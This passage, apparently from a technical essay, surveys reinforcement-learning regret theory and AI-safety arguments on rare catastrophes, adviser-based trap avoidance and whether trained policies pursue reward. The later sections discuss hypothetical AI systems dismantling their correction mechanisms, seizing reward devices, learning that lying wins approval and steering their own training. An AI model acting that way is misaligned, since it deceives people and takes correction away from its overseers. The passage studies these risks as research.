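The lemma follows from summing the advantages over an episode of $\pi'$. On average, $A^\pi(s_k,a_k)$ equals the reward at step $k$ plus $V^\pi(s_{k+1})$ minus $V^\pi(s_k)$. The rewards add up to the return of $\pi'$, and the $V^\pi$ terms cancel except for the first, which leaves $-V^\pi(\rho)$. The 2022 draft of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun credits the lemma to Kakade and Langford, but notes that several earlier proofs had used it implicitly.

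The lemma gives two formulas for start-state regret. If the trained policy plays and the optimal policy supplies the advantages, each advantage is minus a one-step gap, and the result is the sum of gaps derived above. If the optimal policy $\pi^*$ plays and the trained policy supplies the advantages, then

$$R_\rho(\pi)=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\bigl[A^\pi(s_k,a_k)\bigr].$$

The first formula requires the trained policy's states and the optimal continuation, while the second requires the optimal policy's states and the trained policy's continuation. A learner that observes only its own behaviour has its own states and its own continuation, so it lacks one of the two inputs to each formula. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch".

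Suppose a policy in the tree makes the wrong move 19 times in a row and then the right one, for a total reward of 0.05 out of a possible 1. In every state off this path, it chooses wrongly. Each state on the path can be tested by making the other move once and then following the policy. In any of the first 19 states, the other move gives 0.05 immediately but leads to a branch where the policy gets nothing more, so the total is still 0.05. In the last state, the other move gives nothing. No single change of move on the path increases the total, yet the policy's regret is 0.95.

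The second formula shows where the missing reward is. The best path leaves the policy's path at the first move, where switching gains nothing. At each of the other 19 states on the best path, the policy would earn nothing from there on, and the right move would add 0.05. The sum is $19\times0.05=0.95$, all in states the policy never enters. So the large-state-space objection describes a real way for training to fail, in which a learner that improves only in the states it already visits gets stuck far from the optimum. But the learner fails here because training missed those 19 particular states, and it would make no difference if training had missed the other million too.

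### Restarting from chosen states

Kakade and Langford's remedy is to let the learner start episodes in states drawn from a distribution that its designer chooses, which they call a restart distribution. This is slightly weaker than the simulator of Kearns and colleagues. Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, repeats the following steps.

1. It looks for a new policy whose actions have a large average advantage over the states that the current policy visits after such restarts.
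2. It estimates that average advantage from fresh episodes.
3. If the estimate is very small, it stops.
4. Otherwise it mixes the two policies, following the new one with a small probability $\alpha$ at each step and the old one the rest of the time.

The mixing is needed because an advantage measures the effect of taking one action and then returning to the old policy. If the new policy fully replaced the old one, it would visit other states, where its actions might be bad, and the return could fall. With a small enough $\alpha$, a positive average advantage guarantees an improvement.

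A short calculation gives the guarantee for episodes of length $H$. Let $u$ be the distribution of states over which the algorithm looked for improvements, and suppose that no policy has an average advantage above $\varepsilon$ there. In the second regret formula, replace each advantage by the largest one available in that state, and then use the coverage ratio to pass from the optimal policy's visits to $u$:

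$$R_\rho(\pi)\;\le\;H\,\varepsilon\;C\bigl(d^{\pi^*},u\bigr).$$

Kakade and Langford prove the discounted version, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $H$. They also show that the search for a new policy in step 1 succeeds if a regression method predicts advantages with a small average error. This removes the need to control the largest error over all states, which Kakade had identified as an obstacle in his thesis. The number of rounds does not depend on the number of states. If returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the algorithm stops after at most 720,000 rounds.

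The guarantee can still depend on the number of states through the coverage ratio. Suppose the learner in the tree looks for improvements evenly over all 1,048,575 states. The best path has 20 states and the optimal policy spends a twentieth of its time in each, so the ratio is $1{,}048{,}575/20\approx52{,}429$. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, $\varepsilon$ must be below about $10^{-7}$. The condition has to be this strict because two states on the best path with an unused gain of 0.05 each add about $10^{-7}$ to the average over all states. If the learner looked evenly over only the 20 states on the best path, the ratio would be 1 and $\varepsilon=0.005$ would be enough.

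The theorem thus requires the designer to know roughly which states an optimal policy visits. Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge to choose the restarts. A list on Langford's website, *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, describes the result as one "given an oracle to the optimal state distribution". Kakade and Langford also conclude that a large state space is easier to learn in when the optimal policy visits much of it, because the ratio of its state distribution to a broad restart distribution is then small.

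Rémi Munos derived average-error bounds differently in 2003 and 2005, starting from approximate dynamic programming. Earlier bounds in that field had used the largest error in the estimated values. As Agarwal and colleagues summarise them, Munos's results replace this with an average error multiplied by a "concentrability coefficient". The coefficient is also a coverage ratio, but it must cover the visits of every policy, including policies that change their rule from step to step. If data come only from the best path of the tree, the coefficient is infinite even though the optimal policy's ratio is 1. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that a finite coefficient restricts how the environment can behave, whereas a finite ratio for the optimal policy alone does not.

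### What policy-gradient methods guarantee

A policy-gradient method repeatedly adjusts a policy in the direction that raises its expected return fastest. For a policy stored as a table of probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues write this direction as

$$\frac{\partial V^\pi(\nu)}{\partial\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^\pi_\nu(s)\,Q^\pi(s,a),$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of start states in training and $d^\pi_\nu$ is the discounted visitation distribution that follows from it. The strength of the adjustment in a state is proportional to how often the policy visits it. A state that the policy never enters receives no adjustment at all.

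Training can make coverage worse. In a two-state example by Kakade and Langford, the policy at first spends 80% of its time in one state and 20% in the other. As it learns to stay in the first, it visits the second less, so learning there slows down. The second state's share falls as low as $10^{-7}$, and the average reward hardly changes for a very long time.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the plain method nevertheless finds a policy with start-state regret of at most $\varepsilon$, provided that the number of updates exceeds

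$$\frac{64\,\gamma\,S A}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\;C\bigl(d^{\pi^*}_\rho,\nu\bigr)^2,$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The start states used for training, $\nu$, may differ from those used for assessment, $\rho$. What matters is that $\nu$ covers the states the optimal policy visits. If it misses one of them, the bound is infinite. If it covers them ten times more thinly, the bound is a hundred times larger. Xiao later proved a bound that grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$ but keeps the squared ratio. The ratio is at most $S$ if training starts are spread evenly over all states, and it is 1 if they follow the long-run visits of an optimal policy.

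Agarwal and colleagues use a chain of $H+2$ states to show that some condition on coverage is necessary. Every episode starts at one end, the only reward is at the other, and in each state only one of four actions leads towards it. Suppose that the policy chooses this action with a probability below 1/4 everywhere, and that $\gamma=H/(H+1)$. Then the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$ once the chain is long enough for the theorem to apply. With $H=600$, this is below $10^{-71}$, while the policy's regret is at least 75 and no return can exceed 601. The policy can reach every state because it gives every action some probability, but it reaches the far end of the chain too rarely to produce a larger gradient.

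These are exact gradients, computed with full knowledge of the environment. A learner estimating the gradient from its own episodes would almost always get zero, because it would not see the reward. In a similar chain with 50 states, Kakade and Langford calculate that random moves take about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal. A gradient near zero can therefore mean either that a policy is near-optimal or that it hardly ever visits the states where it could improve.

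Agarwal and colleagues stress that the chain is not hard for every algorithm. R-max, the optimistic method from Kakade's thesis, directs the agent to unfamiliar states and solves the chain with a number of samples polynomial in the chain's length. The methods that fail are those that rely on finding a reward by chance.

A variant called the natural policy gradient has a bound that contains neither the number of states nor a coverage ratio. It reaches a start-state regret of $\varepsilon$ after at most

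$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon}$$

updates if its step size is large enough. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, out of a possible return of 10, this is 2,000 updates. The method corrects for how strongly each adjustment changes the policy's behaviour, and for a table of separate entries this correction cancels the visitation weights exactly. Each update multiplies the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ by $\exp\bigl(\eta A^\pi(s,a)/(1-\gamma)\bigr)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It does this equally in states the policy visits constantly and in states it almost never visits.

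But the theorem assumes that the exact advantage of every action is available in every reachable state. It bounds the number of updates but not the work within each one, just as the count of 44 sweeps of value iteration in the previous section left out the time per sweep. In the chain, exact advantages would show which way to go in the last state before the reward, but a learner that depends on its own experience lacks this information because its policy practically never gets there.

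Coverage matters again when the learner has to fit action values to samples. Agarwal and colleagues separate estimation error, which comes from having too few samples and shrinks with more data, from approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data because the chosen family of functions cannot represent the true values exactly. In one version of their bound, the coverage ratio multiplies only the approximation error. The factor on the estimation error can depend on the number of features that describe a state, rather than on the number of states. If the family can represent the values exactly, a learner can therefore do well in a very large state space by generalising from some states to others.

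Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Policy Optimization with Stable at Any Time Guarantee*, call the dependence on the coverage ratio problematic, because start states may not cover the optimal policy's visits in practice. Their algorithm explores by adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It needs no assumption about coverage, but its cumulative regret after $K$ episodes can grow as $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ when there are more states than steps per episode. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better on every problem of this kind. To keep the average regret per episode below a fixed level, $K$ must then grow in proportion to $S$. Wu and colleagues also bound the regret from each step $h$ onwards, measured at the state the learner has reached. The average of this regret over all steps is the own-visitation regret of the successive policies.

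A further mismatch arises in implementation. In theory, the gradient weights the state at step $t$ of an episode by $\gamma^t$, so later states count less. Widely used programs such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) sample all steps of their collected episodes equally, which gives late states too much weight. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that, for policies stored in tables, the incorrectly weighted updates still converge to the optimal return, and in some problems faster than the correct ones.

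Both weightings in that analysis describe visits by the same policy, so the result does not address whether that policy visits the states an optimal policy would. Wang and colleagues assume that an episode can begin in every state where a decision matters, which makes the coverage ratio finite. For other policies, including neural networks, they show under further assumptions that the effect of the wrong weights disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1. That result bounds only how close the gradient comes to zero, and in the chain the gradient was tiny while the regret was large.

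### Compounding errors

A policy that is optimal on its usual path can lose a lot of reward if something pushes it off that path. When the environment reversed 1% of actions in the tree, the policy that was right only on the best path earned 0.902, compared with 0.99 for one that was right everywhere.

The sum of one-step gaps accounts for the difference. On average, the policy makes 1.79 of its 20 decisions off the path, each with a gap of $0.99\times0.05-0.01\times0.05=0.049$, for a total of 0.088. No coverage ratio could have predicted this figure, because the ratio of the new visits relative to the best path is infinite even though the policy leaves the path in only 18% of episodes. A large or infinite ratio means that there is no guarantee, but it does not show that regret is large.

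Researchers first studied the problem in imitation learning, where a program copies the actions of an expert. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if the copy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits, its total loss over $H$ steps can be of the order of $\varepsilon H^2$. One factor of $H$ counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that mistake can affect. In the tree, a copy that errs 1% of the time on the best path and always after leaving it loses the reward of about 2 moves in a 20-move game and about 7 in a 40-move game. A copy that erred 1% of the time in every state would lose the reward of only 0.2 moves in the shorter game and 0.4 in the longer one.

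In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The program plays with its current policy, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the program reached, and the program trains on all the answers collected so far. The training data then include the states that the program's mistakes lead to. If the expert can recover from a single mistake while losing little reward, the loss grows in proportion to $H$ instead of $H^2$.

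In the tree, such training needs $1+2+\dots+19=190$ extra states, which are those reachable with exactly one wrong move. Suppose the policy learns the right action in these states and in the 20 on the best path, but remains wrong everywhere else. With 1% of actions reversed, it makes only 0.105 decisions per episode in states where it is wrong, and its regret falls from 0.088 to 0.005. It is right in 210 of 1,048,575 states, or 0.02%. A policy can therefore tolerate occasional disturbances without learning most of the state space, as long as training included the states that those disturbances lead to. This training would not help against a change that sent the policy into some other part of the tree.

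### Learning from a fixed data set

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a fixed set of recorded states, actions, rewards and next states, and cannot try actions itself. If the records omit part of what an optimal policy would do, no algorithm is guaranteed to match that policy's performance. Offline guarantees therefore usually compare the learned policy only with policies that visit states and actions the data cover.

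The performance difference lemma allows this because it holds for any two policies. Put any comparator $\pi_c$ in the place of the optimal policy and let $\mu$ be the distribution of states in the data. The earlier argument then gives

$$V^{\pi_c}(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\;\le\;H\,\varepsilon\;C\bigl(d^{\pi_c},\mu\bigr),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is again the average advantage still available over the states in $\mu$. The main bound for function approximation by Agarwal and colleagues likewise allows an arbitrary comparator, although their learner collects its own data.

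The same learned policy satisfies the inequality for every comparator, and the bound is tighter for comparators that the data cover well. Data on a state help only if they include the comparator's action there, so the ratio here is computed over pairs of states and actions. If the data come from random play in the tree, the ratio for the optimal policy is $2^{20}$, about a million. A comparator that flips a coin for the first ten moves and plays correctly for the last ten earns 0.75, and its ratio is only $2^{10}=1{,}024$. A data set that is too small to guarantee a reward close to 1 may therefore still be large enough to guarantee one close to 0.75.

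The learner also has to avoid being misled by gaps in the data. Suppose all the recorded players made the wrong first move and then played at random, so the records cover only one half of the tree. The best policy the records cover makes the same first move, plays perfectly afterwards and earns 0.95. The optimal return is 1, so a learner would be right to guess that the other half of the tree is worth more. But the records don't show which moves are rewarded there, and a learner that goes there and guesses its moves earns $0.05+19\times0.025=0.525$ on average.

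Many offline algorithms therefore lower their value estimates for actions with few or no records, a principle called pessimism. R-max instead assumes the best about unknown states, which works when an agent can visit those states and correct its estimates. An offline learner can't visit them, so it would keep acting on its errors. Pessimism also keeps the learned policy near the recorded states, where the learner can use the data to estimate how well the policy will do from then on.

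Low regret against the best policy the data cover is a weaker guarantee than low regret in the rest of the theory. If the recorded players had chosen wrongly at each of the first ten moves, the best covered policy would earn 0.5. A learner that matched it would have no regret against any covered policy, but its start-state regret against the best of all policies would be 0.5.

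## 2018 to 2021: when a low average is enough for safety

A policy with a small average regret can still fail completely in a few states. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a single failure does and whether anyone can repair it.

### How many failures an average allows

State regret is never negative, so the states where it is at least $L$ contribute at least $L$ times their combined weight to the average. For any distribution $w$ over states, therefore,

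$$\Pr_{s\sim w}\bigl(\Delta(s)\ge L\bigr)\;\le\;\frac{R_w(\pi)}{L}.$$

Suppose each episode begins in a freshly drawn state and a regret of 1 means total failure. An average regret of 0.001 then limits total failures to one episode in a thousand, which still allows an expected 1,000 in a million episodes. A policy reaches this limit if it plays perfectly from 99.9% of start states and fails totally from the rest. Another policy with the same average might lose 0.001 in every episode and never fail badly.

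For a 99% chance of no total failure in a million episodes, the probability of failure per episode has to be about $10^{-8}$ or less. To be 95% confident that the probability is below $10^{-8}$, a tester needs about 300 million episodes without a failure, compared with about 3,000 for a probability below one in a thousand. The test episodes also have to come from the same distribution as the ones that matter.

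The designer could instead make the reward reflect how bad a catastrophe is. If a failure reduces the reward by a million instead of 1, an average regret of 0.001 limits the probability of failure to one in a billion. A low average is then always enough, provided that the reward reflects the full size of every loss and the average is over the states the policy will encounter. But this average depends on events that training almost never samples.

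### Low stakes

*Low-stakes alignment* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a setting where nobody has to worry about such rare events. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. All that matters is the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

He argues that when the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but its designers can collect data on the new inputs and retrain it. Each bad decision in the meantime loses little, so the total loss is small. If the inputs change 20 times, and each change affects 1,000 decisions before the system is retrained, and each of those decisions loses at most 0.0001, the total loss is at most 2. The designers don't have to foresee the new inputs. The coverage ratio of the new states to the old training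 data may well be infinite until the next round of training.

To state this formally, let the system make $T$ decisions, with output $y_t$ at time $t$. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the output at time $t$ is $y$ and the system is aligned from then on, meaning that it does what its designers want. Let $D$ be the most that $U_t$ can differ between two outputs, and let $k$ be the number of decisions that pass before a model trained on the latest data is in use. Christiano's goal is a total utility that falls short of an aligned model's by no more than the order of

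$$D\,k\,\sqrt T.$$

The derivation resembles the sum of one-step gaps in the previous section. Write $y_t^*$ for the output an aligned model would give at time $t$. Since $U_t(y_t)$ already assumes aligned decisions from time $t+1$ onwards, it equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. Adding up the differences from start to finish, everything cancels except the first and last terms, so

$$\text{total shortfall}=\sum_t\bigl[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\bigr].$$

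As in that sum, situations the system never reaches do not count. The usual training method for neural networks is stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, each meant to reduce the error on a few examples. If the error is a convex function of the model's parameters (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global one) and the aligned model stays fixed, then by a standard theorem the sum stays within the bound.

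The total value at stake is at most $DT$, and the bound is a fraction $k/\sqrt T$ of that, apart from a constant. With $k=100$, this fraction is 10% after a million decisions and 1% after a hundred million. But if one decision can destroy everything, $D$ is as large as all the value there is, and the bound guarantees nothing.

Christiano concedes that he cannot prove the bound for neural networks, whose errors are not convex. He argues heuristically that the comparator should be the best model that training can find, because weak optimisation would hold back an aligned model too. He also assumes that the training objective measures utility correctly, at least in expectation. He intends the low-stakes setting to separate the problem of finding such an objective from that of making a system robust.

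The argument also requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or take control of resources away from people. Otherwise a single failure could prevent the retraining meant to correct it. In an online exchange about his earlier work, Christiano described the hard case as a model that fails on new inputs by dismantling the mechanism for correcting it.

A system can do harm even when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. Things could still get much worse if people did not understand the steps. Regret would then be small when measured by the training objective but large when measured by what people wanted.

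A reader later argued in a comment on the essay that existing techniques have more or less solved the low-stakes problem, and that the remaining danger comes from systems that act abruptly and irreversibly. The reader offered this as a personal judgement and did not expect anything close to a formal proof.

### High stakes

Christiano argued in 2018 that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough if a powerful system can quickly do irreversible damage. Such a system must never fail too badly, even rarely or on new inputs, and he considered several ways to achieve this.

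In adversarial training, a second program searches for inputs that make the system fail, and the system then trains on them. The search may never find every failure. In Christiano's example, finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds, so the 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years. In verification, researchers try to prove mathematically that no input causes a failure, but this requires a precise definition of failure, which is hard to give for complicated behaviour. Transparency means examining the network's internal workings. Christiano thought this promising for failures in which a system uses its intelligence to do harm, because training can only produce intelligence in parts of the network that are active during training.

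A system that never fails catastrophically may still have a large worst-case regret. A delivery robot that stops whenever it sees something unfamiliar loses the whole value of the delivery, but it does not hurt anyone. Christiano hoped that many models would have a simple property of this kind in every state, with a wide safety margin, so that training could select the best performer among them. This limits the large-state-space objection. Training cannot teach a policy the best action in each of $10^{20}$ unrelated states, but a single rule, such as "stop if unsure", might cover all of them. Anyone relying on such a rule would still have to show that the trained network follows it in untested states.

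One critic doubted that avoiding catastrophe could remain a separate, simple requirement if people used AI for a task as large as preventing nuclear war. Splitting a big task into small decisions and letting several systems vote on each helps only if the systems make different mistakes. If three systems each err 1% of the time, the majority is wrong in 0.03% of cases when their errors are independent, and in 1% when they all make the same mistakes.

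### Average performance minus the worst catastrophe

In the same online discussion, a commenter combined Christiano's two requirements into one score, in order to criticise them. Let $o$ be an observation, $p$ a distribution over observations, $f(o,a)$ the performance of action $a$, and $c(o,\pi(o))$ how catastrophic the policy's behaviour is when it observes $o$. Both $f$ and $c$ are bounded. The score is

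$$V_{p,f,c}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{o\sim p,\;a\sim\pi(o)}\bigl[f(o,a)\bigr]-\max_o c\bigl(o,\pi(o)\bigr).$$

Suppose one policy has an average performance of 0.99 but causes a catastrophe of size 1 on one observation in a billion. Another stops when in doubt, averages 0.95 and never causes a catastrophe. The first policy has the higher average, but its full score is −0.01, while the other policy's is 0.95. The rarity of the dangerous observation does not affect the second term of the score.

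The commenter doubted that this score could stand in for every reasonable utility function. The average adds up a separate contribution from each observation, but the value of an action may depend on what the policy does on other observations. Suppose a policy answers left or right to each of two observations, and is worth 1 if the answers match and 0 if they differ. The averages for "left, left" and "right, right" have the same sum as the averages for "left, right" and "right, left", because both sums contain the same four contributions. The true values of the first pair sum to 2 and those of the second pair sum to 0, so no choice of $f$ makes the average match them. A specially chosen catastrophe term can fix this in such a small example, and the commenter accepted that such terms deal with some cases, but questioned whether suitable and easily found choices of $p$, $f$ and $c$ exist for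 every utility function.

The commenter also gave the example of programming, where a wrong character ruins a program that was correct so far but hardly matters in one that is already broken. Including the history in the state, as a Markov decision process does, would deal with this. The commenter anticipated this reply and argued that the same problem would then arise between episodes, because people can judge only short episodes one at a time, and the value of one episode may depend on the others.

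Christiano answered that the catastrophe term was meant to keep the weights in the average from becoming too large, not to solve this problem. If one observation in a million matters a million times as much as the rest, an average estimated from samples depends mostly on whether the samples include that observation. Treating such cases separately leaves an average that a learner can estimate. He left the dependence between decisions to the overseer, the person or system that scores each action. The overseer could, for instance, penalise a first mistake because of what is likely to follow, but would then have the difficult task of predicting how the rest of the system will behave.

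### Traps

Retraining is no use after some failures. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state after which regret grows in proportion to time, whatever the agent does. Regret here is the total reward the agent loses over a single run without resets, compared with a policy that is optimal from the start.

Her example needs only two states. In the first, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while action $b$ sends it to the second state, where it stays forever with a reward of 0. A second environment is the same except that $a$ and $b$ are swapped. An agent that starts with no information about which environment it is in must choose $a$ first with the same probability $q$ in both. Its expected regret over $T$ steps is then at least $(1-q)T$ in the first environment and $qT$ in the second. These sum to $T$, so for any $T$ the agent's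 expected loss in at least one environment is half or more of the total reward it could have earned.

No learner can therefore have vanishing average regret in every environment. The agent fails because getting the experience it needs is fatal. The large-state-space objection does not explain this failure, since there are only two states.

Own-visitation regret understates the damage done by entering the trap, just as counting poor steps did for the robot that drove down a staircase. If an agent enters the trap on its first move and stays there for the rest of a 1,000-step episode, its start-state regret is 1,000 but its own-visitation regret is only 1.

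Kosoy says that most published regret bounds avoid the problem in one of two ways. Some assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either return the agent to its starting state after each one or start the next from wherever the agent is. If episodes start from the agent's current state, it can fall into a trap and still have low regret in all later episodes. Algorithms with such guarantees for general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not in spaceflight or surgery when no simulation is accurate enough to train in.

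### An adviser who avoids traps

Kosoy's solution is to let the agent delegate. At each step it either acts itself or lets an adviser, such as a human, choose an action from the same set. It then observes what the adviser did and what followed. Kosoy assumes that in every state the adviser

- never takes an action that destroys value in the long run, and
- takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above some $\varepsilon$.

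An adviser can satisfy both conditions and still perform poorly. If no action is dangerous, choosing at random is good enough.

The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser. One of them must be true.

1. At the start of each interval of time, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts a policy that is optimal if the hypothesis is true.
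2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after each step and drops any hypothesis whose probability has become very low.

If the true hypothesis is still on the list, any action that passes the check is one the real adviser might take. The adviser never enters traps, so the agent can avoid a trap without having seen one. The remaining danger is that the agent drops the true hypothesis by mistake, and the bound includes a term for that.

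With discount factor $\gamma$, rewards matter over roughly $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Kosoy proves that regret grows as $h^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations as $h^{1/4}$. If $h$ increases ten-thousandfold, the bound on regret as a share of the possible reward shrinks tenfold, while the number of delegations grows only tenfold. The agent is compared with the optimal policy, so it eventually has to outperform an adviser who merely avoids traps.

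The bound is weak for short lives because it contains a factor that grows faster than the number of hypotheses. With 10 hypotheses, two actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a value of 1 for Kosoy's measure of how harmful an ordinary error is, $h$ has to exceed about 55 million steps before the bound falls below the largest possible loss, even ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant. The result also covers only finite numbers of states and actions, and the designer has to adjust the algorithm to $\gamma$ in advance.

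The assumption about the adviser is the most demanding part. The theorem replaces the requirement that the agent be safe in every state with a requirement that the adviser be. That may be reasonable for a surgeon doing a familiar operation, but less so if the agent leads the adviser into situations that no human has dealt with before. Kosoy has described such assumptions as a starting point, to be weakened once there is a solution that works with them.

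### Later work on rare catastrophes

More recent theory measures the probability of catastrophe directly. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the reward for an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Regret is measured against a mentor whom the agent can ask for help. Total regret that grew as $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, would be good by the usual standards, but it could reach 1,000 after a million steps, and the agent would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The goal is therefore "subconstant" regret, a total that shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. If the mentor is optimal, the total can't fall during a run, so the agent has to be set up more cautiously for longer runs.

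*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) shows that this is no harder than achieving sublinear regret in ordinary online learning, if the agent has a mentor and what it learns in one state carries over to similar states. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in states close to those it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent could never make a mistake, which the paper proves impossible even under quite favourable conditions. The paper leaves open whether an agent with only one life and irreversible actions can also earn a high reward while asking for help less and less often.

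The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise warns in its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely when its inputs change or an adversary supplies the worst possible prompt. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. It wants to base the estimate on the network's internal workings instead of on sampling alone. ARC conjectures that such estimates can always be at least as accurate as sampling, on average over randomly drawn networks of a given design, but the plan needs an accurate estimate for one particular trained network.

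## 2022 to 2024: the dispute over whether trained policies maximise reward

Researchers concerned about advanced AI have often assumed that a capable system trained on rewards will pursue reward for its own sake, for instance by seizing the device that delivers it. Alex Turner disputed this assumption in 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He said he had once shared it, and he named Sutton and Barto among those who still did. Other researchers replied at length, and much of their disagreement is about which states count and which other policies a trained policy has to match, although they rarely put it in terms of regret.

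### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his example, such an agent would rather receive the reward that normally comes from eating pizza than eat the pizza. The definition concerns only what the agent chooses, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. Turner predicts that trained agents generally will not meet it.

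His reason is what a reward does to a neural network. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, updates the network's parameters $\theta$ after a batch of episodes by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\sum_i R_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{actions in episode }i),$$

where $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$ and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Each gradient points in the direction that makes the actions of that episode more likely, and the return determines how far the parameters move in that direction. An episode that never took place adds nothing to the sum.

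Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot was not thinking about the button, the press does not strengthen any habit of seeking it. If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner thinks it will leave the button alone, because it cares about rubbish and will foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button instead of binning rubbish.

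One objection is that training selects agents for high reward. Turner replies that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected people for genetic fitness, yet most people do not aim for it.

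Turner then considers the convergence theorems, which give conditions under which an algorithm is certain to find an optimal policy. If they described real agents, he argues, a learning algorithm could force its agent to become a drug addict. Value iteration would propagate the high value of a drug on the other side of the world back to the agent's current state, and the agent would have to go and get it. Real agents avoid this because they do not try everything, and an agent that did would soon kill itself. Turner concludes that the theorems "don't apply even a little".

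This is right about Q-learning but applies less well to value iteration, Turner's example. Value iteration calculates from a complete description of the environment without trying any actions, so an agent using it would fail to find the drug only if the description were wrong or its computer too slow.

In a later online discussion, Turner questioned the idea of training "until convergence". Anyone who appeals to infinite training has to say which distribution supplies the infinite data and whether the agent may interfere with its own training. An agent that can set its learning rate to zero breaks the assumptions of the theorems. In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, he also called the focus on optimal policies a holdover from the days of "tiny toy problems", when an algorithm could store every state in a table and find the optimum in reasonable time. The 20-move tree would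 be one of these problems, since a table of about two million entries covers all its states and actions.

### What training easily reaches

One commenter on *Reward is not the optimization target* accepted that exploration is incomplete but drew a different conclusion. The commenter argued that rewards make an agent more likely to do what the reward function rewards, and that many rounds of this produce an agent that is "on-distribution optimal". Such an agent approximately maximises reward in states that were easy to reach during training, but its goals may not carry over to other states. The commenter's examples of hard-to-reach states were one in which the Bitcoin blockchain is 20 million blocks long, when it had about 750,000 at the time, and one in which the agent has tampered with its own workings before it was clever enough to understand them.

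This position is not especially reassuring, because people worry about some of the easily reached states. The commenter noted that an agent rewarded for winning people's approval can easily discover that lying wins it.

Of the four measures, "on-distribution optimal" is a claim about training-distribution regret or own-visitation regret. It does not specify whether the agent does as well as any policy that stays within the easily reached states or as well as any policy at all, and these standards can be very different.

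Turner did not accept even the weaker claim for every agent. Turner endorsed as plausible another commenter's scenario in which an agent earns 1 for human approval and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the agent earns approval by being honest and helpful, so training strengthens those habits. Later it becomes able to recognise that tricking people would also earn approval. By then it cares about honesty, and it avoids anything resembling a trick so that training cannot make it deceptive. If honest answers earned approval 90% of the time and skilful deception 99%, this agent would have a regret of 0.09 in each one-answer episode, in states it regularly visits.

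Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, doubted this scenario. He argued that training in a complicated environment should reward trying new things in case they turn out well, and that this habit would push an agent towards reward-optimal behaviour in all the states it knows how to reach and handle. Turner answered that experience would refine the habit. An agent that noticed its values drifting in a way it disliked would learn to explore only where such drift seemed unlikely, much as Turner is curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime. He said he was not very confident that this would hold for AI.

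Christiano agreed with Turner that gradient descent does not find optimal policies, but still expected it to favour reward-seeking over time. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing what it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, because completing the task and earning reward almost never coincide perfectly. Whoever scores the task will sometimes make mistakes, and an agent will encounter them in ordinary training without any unusual exploration.

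Lukas Finnveden strengthened the point, arguing that an agent trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating. Steven Byrnes replied that regularisation could outweigh this slight advantage. Training methods often include regularisation, which favours some solutions over others for reasons unrelated to reward.

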